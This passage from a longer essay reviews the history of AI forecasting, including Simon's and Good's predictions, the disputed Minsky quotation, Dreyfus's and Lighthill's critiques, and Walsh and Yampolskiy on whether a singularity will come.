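| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, though not in a title match |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 if the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, was important enough; 2026 at the latest |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
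| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs | Never, read strictly |

The music prediction is hard to score because Simon didn't say how many critics had to approve. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and a "competent judge" had told him that the results were interesting.

Simon's chess prediction was thirty years out, or "off by a factor of 4" by his own reckoning, as *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* recounts. He also expected programmers to teach computers the strategies of expert players, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. Deep Blue instead won through sheer speed of calculation, and Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, said it was not an AI project "in any way".

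The psychology prediction is sometimes quoted incompletely. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) omits the last few words, and a prediction that theories will consist of "qualitative statements" could hardly fail. The full prediction failed. Even Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which was sympathetic to the idea, was running no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Most psychologists accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, and even then most of their theories were not programs.

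The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the talk as soon as it appeared. According to Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor*, he thought the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. He especially disliked the use of "think", "learn" and "create" without definitions. Simon and Newell answered that they meant the words exactly as they are used of people.

Simon never took the predictions back. In an email exchange with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, adding, "Some people never seem to learn." Machines did eventually do what he predicted in chess and mathematics, but he had said "within ten years" in all four predictions.

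### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast, from 1960, was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

Simon expected that in 1980 people would still have the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as manual work on rough ground, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser takes this list as a sign that Simon didn't expect machines to match people at everything.

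But comparative advantage is about who should do a job when both people and machines could do it. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and clears rough ground twice as fast. If machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them for the accounts and leave the ground to people, although the machines are better at both. Simon's list is therefore compatible with machines that can do everything. He also began the twenty-year claim with "technologically" and the list of jobs with "economically", which suggests that he was separating what machines could do from what they would be used for. He seems to have predicted that machines would be able to do any job by 1980, which they were nowhere near doing, but he did not predict that they would have taken everyone's job by then.

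### Good's moving date

I. J. Good, whose idea lies behind the singularity, gave four dates in eleven years:

| Written | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful" artificial brain | About 1979, give or take a factor of 1.5 in the waiting time (1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | A machine that can design better machines, followed by an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1964, published 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More likely than not by the end of the century |
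| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

All of these dates have passed. Between 1962 and 1970, the expected date moved sixteen years later, so in 1970 the machine was expected to take eight years longer to arrive than in 1962.

The first forecast was more cautious than it looks. Good (1959) thought it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that someone would build the brain within the next hundred years, and his figure of twenty years applied only if that happened. Suppose he put the chance of this at 60 per cent and, if it did happen, thought it two-thirds likely to happen by 1989. His overall chance for 1989 would then have been 40 per cent. The hundred years run until 2059, so that part of the forecast is still open.

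In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, one could then probably build the equivalent of a baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a better one. Good estimated the cost at about $500 million, though it might be ten times more or less. He added that he might be wrong and that machines might reach a limit, in which case the best hope for science would be specially bred geniuses.

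Good was much better at predicting what the machine would be like than when it would arrive. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1964) expected a very large artificial neural network that did huge numbers of operations at once. It would be good with ordinary language and would learn meanings from experience and from reward and punishment, so nobody would have to solve every problem of semantics first. Today's leading systems are not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, but they fit much of this description. He also suggested linking the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, which has not become common practice. Even his forecast for ordinary hardware was too early. He thought large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses per second by about 1980, but commercial processors reached that speed only around 2000.

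### Minsky and the *Life* magazine quotation

Marvin Minsky began cautiously. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, his 1961 survey of the field, said that an era was beginning that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate, but he added that guessing about the future was not his purpose. Elsewhere that year he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. Minsky, then 33, died in 2016, before any machine had done so, though he had said only that it might happen.

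In 1967 Marvin Minsky was convinced that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The forecast failed. By 1997 a computer could beat the world chess champion, but no computer could hold an ordinary conversation or make sense of an unfamiliar room.

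The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky comes from a November 1970 article by Brad Darrach in *Life* magazine. Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". According to Darrach, other researchers thought fifteen years was more realistic.

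Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser collected the evidence:

- Two historians of AI, Daniel Crevier and Pamela McCorduck, report that Minsky protested in writing when the article came out. In a later interview he called the quotation "made up".
- Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described watching the robot Shakey hurry from office to office, but Raphael said that the team was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything.
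- Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth. Crevier says it could barely get down a straight corridor.

It remains uncertain whether Minsky gave the forecast of three to eight years in 1970. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal, and Minsky's account of what he had believed at the time may not be reliable. He remembered agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record of him quoting this is from 1981, after the optimism had faded. Still, three to eight years would have been a drastic change from the "generation" he had given in 1967. The only witness for the shorter forecast also got a great deal else wrong, so it is fairer to judge Minsky by the 1967 one.

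### Why they expected it to be quick

The early results came fast. The Social Science Research Council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* (1958) reported that by 1957 one computer had learned to recognise a simple pattern, another could find proofs in logic and a third played amateurish chess. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) described a program that proved geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes.

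Some of the results also looked clever. Good was impressed by a computer's proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. For a triangle AOB with OA equal to OB, schoolbooks usually draw an extra line down the middle. The proof Good described instead compares the triangle with its mirror image, BOA. The sides match, so the triangles are congruent, and the angle at A equals the angle at B. Good thought this proof was better than anything the programmers would have come up with themselves.

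Minsky argued in 1961 that the same model of computer, the IBM 704, was solving problems about ten times as difficult as those it had solved two or three years earlier. If better programs alone had produced that gain, it was natural to expect a lot more from them.

Armstrong and colleagues think the optimism of 1955 was reasonable at the time. The Dartmouth proposers were used to getting results by making simple models of complicated problems. Computers already did long calculations that only highly skilled people had been able to do, so it seemed likely that they would soon manage things that everybody can do, such as understanding a sentence. But seeing, moving about and talking turned out to be much harder to program than logic and algebra, a pattern researchers later named Moravec's paradox.

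Chess encouraged the same mistake. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote in 1983 that the first AI researchers believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could find these in chess as easily as anywhere else. Chess was also convenient to study because it has exact rules and a clear winner. But Feigenbaum and McCorduck noted that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, while plenty of brilliant people play badly. The computer that eventually beat the world champion could do almost nothing else.

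The early programs mostly worked by search, which means trying possible steps until some sequence of them solves the problem. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 five-step sequences, which a computer can check, but a hundred billion billion twenty-step sequences. Minsky put the number of paths through a game of chess at about 10¹²⁰ and wrote that faster hardware alone would never be enough. Researchers hoped to cut the search down with *heuristics*, rules of thumb for picking out promising steps. These worked well on small, tidy problems, but nobody found a set that worked on everything.

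When the inventor Danny Hillis first visited the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory in 1974, the field seemed to be in "explosive growth". He recalled that a few years later "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". Newell had turned to the problem earlier, working more and more after the first burst of programs on the limitations that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind, according to *Allen Newell* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir.

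### When the hype peaked

Muehlhauser concludes from the histories and the original forecasts that hype about human-level AI was at its height from 1956 to 1973. Some of it was wilder than anything Simon wrote. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* recalls that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who had built a simple neural network called the Perceptron, said in 1958 that it would be possible to make brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. Good remarked drily in 1959 that one of Rosenblatt's main contributions had been to choose a good name and get a lot of publicity.

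Many researchers and engineers did not share the excitement. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. In 1961, when Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much military thinking on their own before 1980. This left fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners, but Licklider added that the figure "may be 10 or 500". Most early papers on AI gave no forecast, and in a 1972 survey about three-quarters of the computer scientists who answered expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years. The famous quotations come from the people most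 willing to make predictions, who were probably also among the most optimistic.

Historians disagree about when optimism about AI faded. Some point to 1966, when a committee reported that useful machine translation was not in sight, and others to 1973, when the Lighthill report led to cuts to AI funding in Britain. Nils Nilsson, however, counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years. Muehlhauser found more agreement that most researchers knew by the early to mid-1970s that human-level AI would be very hard to build.

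The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task. One of them, R1, worked out which parts were needed for customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and was saving the company an estimated 40 million dollars a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Some of the publicity was grander. Japan announced a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers", and *Fortune* opened a 1982 article by comparing real machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, though it added that computer "thought" would need many more years to rise above "the idiot level".

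Muehlhauser's judgement that this boom was not about human-level AI rests partly on a collection of published forecasts, which has only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three were extrapolated from trends in computer power and had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that the collection had missed, so the count is weak evidence by itself. What researchers said at the time is better evidence. In 1984 a panel of senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn colleagues what would happen if expectations rose too high again. The same year, Minsky complained that expert systems mostly used programming techniques from twenty years before, which had become practical only because computers were cheaper.

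## What did Hubert Dreyfus and James Lighthill get right and wrong?

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that worked largely for the US military, hired Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to look at artificial intelligence. His brother Stuart worked with computers at RAND. Paul Armer of RAND thought he was hiring an impartial critic, according to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. Dreyfus wrote a scathing attack on the whole field, and Armer delayed publishing it for a while before deciding that disliking its conclusion "was no reason not to publish it". *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who had got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. Newell and Simon, whose research RAND had asked Dreyfus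 to evaluate, criticised the paper vigorously (Brey, 2001).

Eight years later a British research council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to review the same field, and he was nearly as gloomy as Dreyfus. Both men were outsiders who described the AI of their time more accurately than many of the people building it, but they were less accurate about what later methods could do.

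### Success, then stagnation

Dreyfus found that research on game playing, problem solving and translation had each produced striking success on easy cases, followed by very little. In 1956, a chess program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, the only progress he saw was that programs could play on a full-sized board, though they played badly.

In problem solving, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had used heuristics to prove 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Hao Wang then wrote a program without heuristics that proved all 52 in under five minutes. Herbert Gelernter, whose own program proved theorems in geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but by 1963 no machine had done so.

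Machine translation cost the most. Anthony Oettinger had produced an automatic dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on the field. By 1963 Oettinger called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim". Pattern recognition had no easy early success, but the promises made about it also failed. One researcher had said in 1957 that a device would read a whole page at a glance in about two years. Six years later Oettinger expected machines to read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

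Two leading researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. He was arguing that easy and hard tasks might not lie on a single scale, in which case success with the easy ones would be no evidence about the hard ones.

### What people do instead of searching

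Dreyfus explained the stagnation by comparing the programs with people. Newell and Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud, who first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". The best evidence suggested that players consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so this one could hardly have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention to the rook while staying on the fringes of his consciousness. He doubted that the player had been searching unconsciously, because someone who could do that brilliantly would have had no reason to stop halfway and finish the job slowly and consciously.

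People can also tell what is essential to a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its proofs by ignoring unimportant details, but they had first sorted its twelve rules of logic themselves, into eight that made essential changes and four that did not. Dreyfus remarked that this sorting was the part that needed insight.

The third ability was *tolerance of ambiguity*. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had imagined a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because they know roughly how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out, and that giving the computer an encyclopedia wouldn't help, since the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Dreyfus added that meaning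 depends on what people are trying to do, and that listeners make a phrase only as precise as the situation requires. For example, "Stand near me" means one distance when said to a child in a crowd and another when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

Dreyfus thought that recognising a face or an unfamiliar Cézanne takes all three abilities. There may be no list of features that every Cézanne shares, and we recognise a new one by its likeness to a typical one.

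This is a good account of what the programs lacked, but it is less reliable as an account of the mind, because so much of it rests on how thinking feels. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, pointed out in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that a clear blue sky looks unbroken even though we see it with a mosaic of separate cells in the retina. A chess player might likewise search through possible moves without noticing.

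### Rule-following programs and digital computers

Behind the researchers' confidence, Dreyfus saw an assumption that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, split it into four:

- The *biological* assumption is that the brain works by on-off switching, as a digital computer does.
- The *psychological* assumption is that the mind works by applying rules to separate bits of information.
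- The *epistemological* assumption is that, however people actually think, everything they know can be written down as rules for a machine.
- The *ontological* assumption is that the world itself consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense independently of the others.

He replaced them with the body, the situation and human needs, which he thought let people see what matters without consulting rules. Oettinger, who wrote the preface, was struck that Dreyfus saw computers as limited "not so much by being mindless, as by having no body".

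Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an intelligent artificial agent with a body, from components sufficiently like a person's, but he doubted that anyone could do it with a digital computer. Muehlhauser thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant only one programmed in the symbolic style of the day. That is a fair reading of many passages, but Dreyfus also argued in his 1965 paper that digital machines as such can't take in the information that everyday life requires.

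Part of this argument uses the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor can usually decide from the horse's age, jockey and past performance. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and such possibilities are endless. A machine that checked them all would never place its bet, and one that ignored some would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

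Dreyfus thought other problems would send a program round in circles. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on who is attacking, who is ahead and what other threats there are, and these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A program therefore has to settle for a crude definition of danger or never finish defining it, whereas a person makes the idea only as exact as the next move requires. He concluded that there was a limit to what digital computers could do, "near or far off", and he sorted intelligent activities accordingly:

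| Kind of activity | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Learning nonsense syllables, translating word by word | Success |
| Simple formal tasks | Noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | Success |
| Complex formal tasks | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Only a little progress |
| Non-formal tasks | Everyday language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Failure |

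Dreyfus weakened his own argument by accepting that the brain obeys physics and chemistry, and that a digital computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical system, including a brain. He dismissed this as useless in practice because nobody knew the brain's equations, and solving even the simplest would take far too long.

He also saw that a computer can calculate a process in steps that the process itself doesn't go through. For example, it can work out in separate steps how a chemical solution settles into equilibrium, though the solution doesn't settle in separate steps. Dreyfus used this to argue that brains need not work like computers. But it also means that a machine that does only exact arithmetic can carry out a process that doesn't, at any higher level, apply rules to clear-cut facts. So the limits he found in rule-following programs need not be limits of digital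 computers.

### The game against Mac Hack

In 1965, Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," and noted that only two years remained before Simon's forecast date for a computer to become world champion. He also wrote that a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Later writers turned his account of that loss into a prediction. *MacHack Attack* says he asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old, and CASTAC, an anthropology blog, makes a similar claim.

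In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt, at MIT. Papert wrote that he had arranged the game, though according to a recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki, a colleague called Sussman brought Dreyfus over. *Hubert Dreyfus*, a page in an online chess database, records that Dreyfus lost in 37 moves. Simon called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". A computing newsletter printed the moves with no comment except Dreyfus's own words about amateur chess.

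Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. In his 1972 book he called himself a "rank amateur". *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, calls that description generous and judges him a beginner. Mac Hack was rated about 1440, roughly the level of an ordinary club player, so its win over Dreyfus was no great feat.

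Dreyfus's defence is sound for the sentence people quoted, but not for the rest of the paper. There he put chess among the complex formal tasks and concluded that significant developments in that area "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Mac Hack ran on an ordinary digital computer, as did the programs that later beat the best players in the world. He was right, however, to expect that a player who could zero in on an interesting position and let a machine count out the alternatives would be a formidable opponent.

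### Papert's reply and the later verdicts

Papert's memo, subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, is if anything ruder than the paper it attacks. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's facts were almost always wrong, and that his own maiden Aunt Agatha held the same opinions about machines for more honest reasons. The memo also contains some good arguments.

Papert replied to the horse race example that people miss decisive facts too. He argued that if a machine is unintelligent because it sometimes does worse than an intelligent person, then everybody at the racetrack is unintelligent as well. He called judging machines this way the "superhuman human fallacy". He also complained that when one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem had no solution, without asking whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. He wrote that Dreyfus's theory took account of "no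 number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". This criticism has held up best, since today's language models depend on computers far more than a million times larger than those of the time.

Papert was also right to defend Simon, whom Dreyfus had accused of keeping quiet about the failures in chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon had called their program's play "mediocre", and Dreyfus quoted them saying so a few pages after making the accusation.

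Dreyfus was the better judge of the state of the field, though. Papert denied that AI was stagnating. He thought it was maturing as aviation had, when people who built and flew whole aeroplanes gave way to specialists in particular problems, and that outsiders mistook this change for stagnation. Within about five years, most researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be.

Muehlhauser at first suspected that Dreyfus's critics were right, but changed his mind when he read Dreyfus's 1965 paper. He judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons", and found that the few AI researchers who replied had often misrepresented them. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh reached much the same view in *AI prediction case study 2*. They thought Dreyfus went wrong mainly by making his predictions too extreme, as when he wrote that researchers could do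 "nothing directly" towards building intelligent machines.

Armstrong and his co-authors also think a reasonable person in 1965 could have dismissed the paper, since Dreyfus had no expertise in AI and was contradicting people who did. A reader of their study raised a different doubt, that someone who always says machines will fail may earn a good record without having learned anything, just as a program that always answers "A" will be right 75 per cent of the time if three-quarters of the cases belong to class A. This is a useful warning about professional sceptics, but it is unfair to the 1965 paper, because Dreyfus expected machines to succeed at two kinds of task and have trouble with the other two, and he gave reasons for the difference.

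Both verdicts come from people who already knew the boom had ended badly, as Muehlhauser acknowledges. The verdicts also predate large language models, which cast much more doubt on Dreyfus's claims about AI's limits.

### Did neural networks prove Dreyfus wrong?

Dreyfus approvingly quoted Claude Shannon, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth summer, who thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which single components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That describes a neural network well, because what the network has learned is spread over a huge number of adjustable values, hardly any of which means much alone. Training changes these values gradually to improve the network's answers.

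In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four areas in which Dreyfus had found stagnation and judged that neural networks now outperformed people in all but problem solving. The mathematical results of 2026 make even that exception look doubtful. Language models also have no trouble interpreting "The box was in the pen." As Dreyfus would have expected, progress came after researchers stopped trying to write intelligence down as rules.

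But Shannon and Dreyfus were hoping for a new type of computer, whereas today's networks are a new type of program running on digital chips. Dreyfus said that would not work, because he thought intelligent machines would have to be non-digital in the long run.

Dreyfus had considered learning too. He knew of a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated and adjusted its own tests for recognising patterns, but it had been tried on only five letters. He also argued that nobody can learn a language without already having the human abilities he had described, so a computer that lacked them could not make up for it by learning. Language models undermine this argument, because either they use language well without those abilities or they gained them through training on a digital computer.

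In the 1980s Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described AI as a contest between two schools, one that manipulated symbols and one that simulated neurons. They preferred the second, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had something like human needs and a human body. Language models have neither, though they learn from text written by people who had both. The brothers' doubt has held up better for physical skills, which machines have handled much less well than language.

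Papert, whose memo was the fiercest reply to Dreyfus, also helped to discourage research on neural networks, the approach that eventually overcame most of Dreyfus's objections. In 1969, a year after the memo, he and Minsky published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser cites, money for research on networks soon dwindled to almost nothing.

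By 2007 Dreyfus was saying that he had won, and he was right as far as AI built from hand-written rules was concerned. He died in April 2017, two months before researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill was best known for his work on the flow of fluids. His report to the Science Research Council, published in 1973, divided AI into three parts, and he chose their letters to fit:

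- A was *advanced automation*, which meant building machines for practical jobs such as reading print, recognising speech or guiding missiles.
- C was *computer-based study of the central nervous system*, which used programs to test theories in psychology and brain science.
- B was the *bridge* between them, and also stood for *building robots*. It covered general-purpose machines that could see, handle objects, use language and solve problems.

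Lighthill thought advanced automation (A) and computer-based research on the central nervous system (C) were respectable work with modest results. He thought robot building (B), which was meant to connect them, was failing, and that without it there was no reason to treat A and C as one subject. He wrote that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". He also repeated a suggestion that men might build robots to make up for being unable to give birth.

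Lighthill's main technical argument was about the *combinatorial explosion*. The number of ways to combine the items in a store of knowledge grows far faster than the store itself. If a program might need any subset of *n* facts, there are 2ⁿ possible subsets. With 20 facts there are about a million, which a computer can check, but with 40 there are about a trillion, and with 100 more than a million trillion trillion. A program that does well in a toy world of a few coloured blocks may therefore be useless in an ordinary room. Faster hardware hardly helps, because doubling the computer's speed makes room for only one more fact. Lighthill noticed that the programs that escaped the explosion were mostly those into which people had built a lot of their own knowledge of a task, and these programs worked only on that task.

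This argument is close to what Dreyfus had said about chess, without the philosophy. It explained well why programs based on search had stalled, but it doesn't apply to every program, because a program need not search through the combinations. A trained neural network produces each word of its answer with a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic, however many combinations of facts might have been relevant. The trade-off is that the network is sometimes wrong and must first be trained with an enormous amount of calculation.

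Lighthill also predicted that over the next 25 years A and C would gradually merge into the subjects they served, such as engineering and psychology, while the bridge between them failed. This was a fairly good forecast for the late 1990s, when machines could read printed text and play excellent chess but general-purpose robots were still far off. It looks worse after fifty years, because neural networks are the kind of bridge he had given up on. They began as models of the brain, and engineers now use the same basic method for speech, images, text and robots. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on them, was a doctoral student in Edinburgh when the report came out.

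### The debate and the money

In 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London in which Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. His opponents were Donald Michie, who led the robot research at Edinburgh; John McCarthy, from Stanford; and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied perception.

Michie's best evidence was Freddy, an Edinburgh robot with a camera and a mechanical hand, which could pick the parts of a toy out of a heap and assemble them. This was impressive for its time, but it did little to answer Lighthill, who had never denied that robots could succeed in small, carefully arranged settings. Gregory argued that trying to make machines see teaches us what seeing involves.

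McCarthy attacked Lighthill's three categories. He said AI was a subject of its own, the study of how people or machines can solve problems, and needed no justification from industry or brain science. He also said AI researchers had been working on the combinatorial explosion from the start, so Lighthill had not discovered it. Both points were fair, but although researchers had known about the problem for twenty years, nobody on the platform could show a program that had overcome it outside a narrow task.

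The report had more effect than the debate. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government relied on it when deciding to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Funding returned in the 1980s after another review, the Alvey report, which was partly a response to Japan's plans for intelligent computers. The cuts show that the government believed Lighthill. They are poor evidence that he was right or that he was destructive, though they are sometimes cited as proof of one or the other. If the government had kept funding the same kind of research, the programs might well have stayed stuck for as long as they did elsewhere.

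### Knowledge nobody can write down

The part of Dreyfus's argument with the most life left in it concerns *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people have but can't put into words. Most of us can ride a bicycle or recognise a friend's walk without being able to explain how. Dreyfus took much of this from Michael Polanyi, who had argued with Turing and Newman in Manchester. In 2026 the computer scientist Peter Denning put forward a modern version, claiming that tacit knowledge cannot be encoded for a machine. Spelled out as an argument against human-level AI, it goes like this:

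1. Human expertise depends heavily on tacit knowledge.
2. A computer can use only what has an encoding it can process.
3. Nobody can encode tacit knowledge.
4. So no computer will ever have human expertise.

"Encode" has two meanings in this argument. If it means that a person writes the knowledge down, the third step is plausible but the second is false, because a machine can also learn. If it means that the knowledge ends up stored in the machine in some form, the second step is true, but the third doesn't follow from people's inability to explain their skills. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned go by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player, although nobody had told it what a good position looks like. Its skill is stored in its network, as a human player's is in the brain, and neither can be read off as a set of rules.

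Dreyfus reported that Arthur Samuel's checkers program, an early example of a program that learned partly from experience, had beaten a former champion of Connecticut. But he classed checkers as a simple formal task and didn't ask where the program's skill had come from.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. A machine can learn a skill nobody can describe only if there is something to learn from, such as recordings, examples or a score for each attempt. Every game of Go has a clear winner to learn from, and the internet has plenty of text. There is much less data on how a good nurse notices that a patient is about to get worse, or how a potter feels that the clay is too wet. Cameras, sensors and robots could reduce this shortage of data and practice, so it is a reason to expect machines to learn some skills late, but it doesn't show that they never will.

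## What does Toby Walsh argue?

Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, expects machines to become more intelligent than people. He still appears in lists of sceptics beside writers who say "never", probably because his best-known paper is titled *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. In it, Walsh (2016) wrote, "I am not predicting that AI will fail to achieve super-human intelligence." He thought it was "just 30 or 40 years away", or between 2046 and 2056. He doubted only that machines would then improve themselves in a runaway process.

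His title plays on *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity around 2045.

Walsh still expects machines to catch up with people. His later book *2062: The World that AI Made* is named after the year he gives for machines becoming as intelligent as people. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (July 2025), Walsh called it scientifically plausible that AI will match and probably exceed human intelligence within our children's lifetime, and added that AGI "might even happen in our own lifetime". He wasn't very worried, because he thinks that the danger comes from power rather than intelligence, and that any AGI will have to compete with other people's AGIs.

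In the 2016 paper, Walsh defined the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially. This is a lower bar than the strict mathematical singularity, which reaches infinity at a definite date, so he was denying more than he needed to. He also noted that whether intelligence is "running away" depends partly on how we measure it, because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He set this problem aside by assuming that some reasonable scale exists.

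If Walsh is right, we may still get superhuman machines, but "we might just have to program much of this painfully ourselves." Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered Walsh's six arguments one by one in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). Yampolskiy had himself published nearly the same six arguments in 2015, but he leaned towards thinking that the singularity will happen.

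### Speed and the human level

Walsh responded to enthusiasts, who often point out that silicon is much faster than nerve cells. He argued that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess, an example he adapted from Vinge. People need years of experience and training as well as quick brains, and he saw no clear way to skip those years by raising a computer's clock speed.

Yampolskiy replied that a dog's brain is a neural network much like ours, so with thousands of years of training it might learn to play a decent game of chess. Some people who are missing most of their brain have near-normal abilities, which suggests to him that brain tissue is quite general. He also noted that many intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster thinker would score higher. But he admitted that a dog may lack structures it would need, and that all this is speculation until someone simulates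 one.

Neither version of the dog argument settles much, because a singularity would start from a machine that can already do AI research. If that machine thought a hundred times faster than a person, it could do a century's thinking in a year, but it would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

Walsh called his second argument "anthropocentric". Bostrom had written that human-level AI would quickly lead to AI beyond that level, and Walsh asked why the human level should be the tipping point. Intelligence ranges from cockroaches through mice to people. People also differ in intelligence, so it isn't clear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. We learned from Copernicus and Darwin that we are less special than we thought, and Walsh expected us to learn the same about our intelligence from AI.

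Yampolskiy answered with the Church–Turing thesis, which holds roughly that a person following rules, given unlimited time and paper, could calculate exactly what a simple idealised computer could. He took this to mean that people are equivalent to universal machines, which are special. But a cheap phone is also universal, as Babbage's Analytical Engine would have been, and neither redesigns itself.

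A better reason to care about the human level is that people currently design AI. Once a machine can do that work as well as they do, a company can run thousands of copies of it. Walsh considered a version of this argument and objected that it assumes we are clever enough to build a machine that is clever enough to start improving itself. But he had already predicted that we will build superhuman machines, which leaves the possibility that even a superhuman machine would be bad at improving itself.

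### Doing a task and getting better at it

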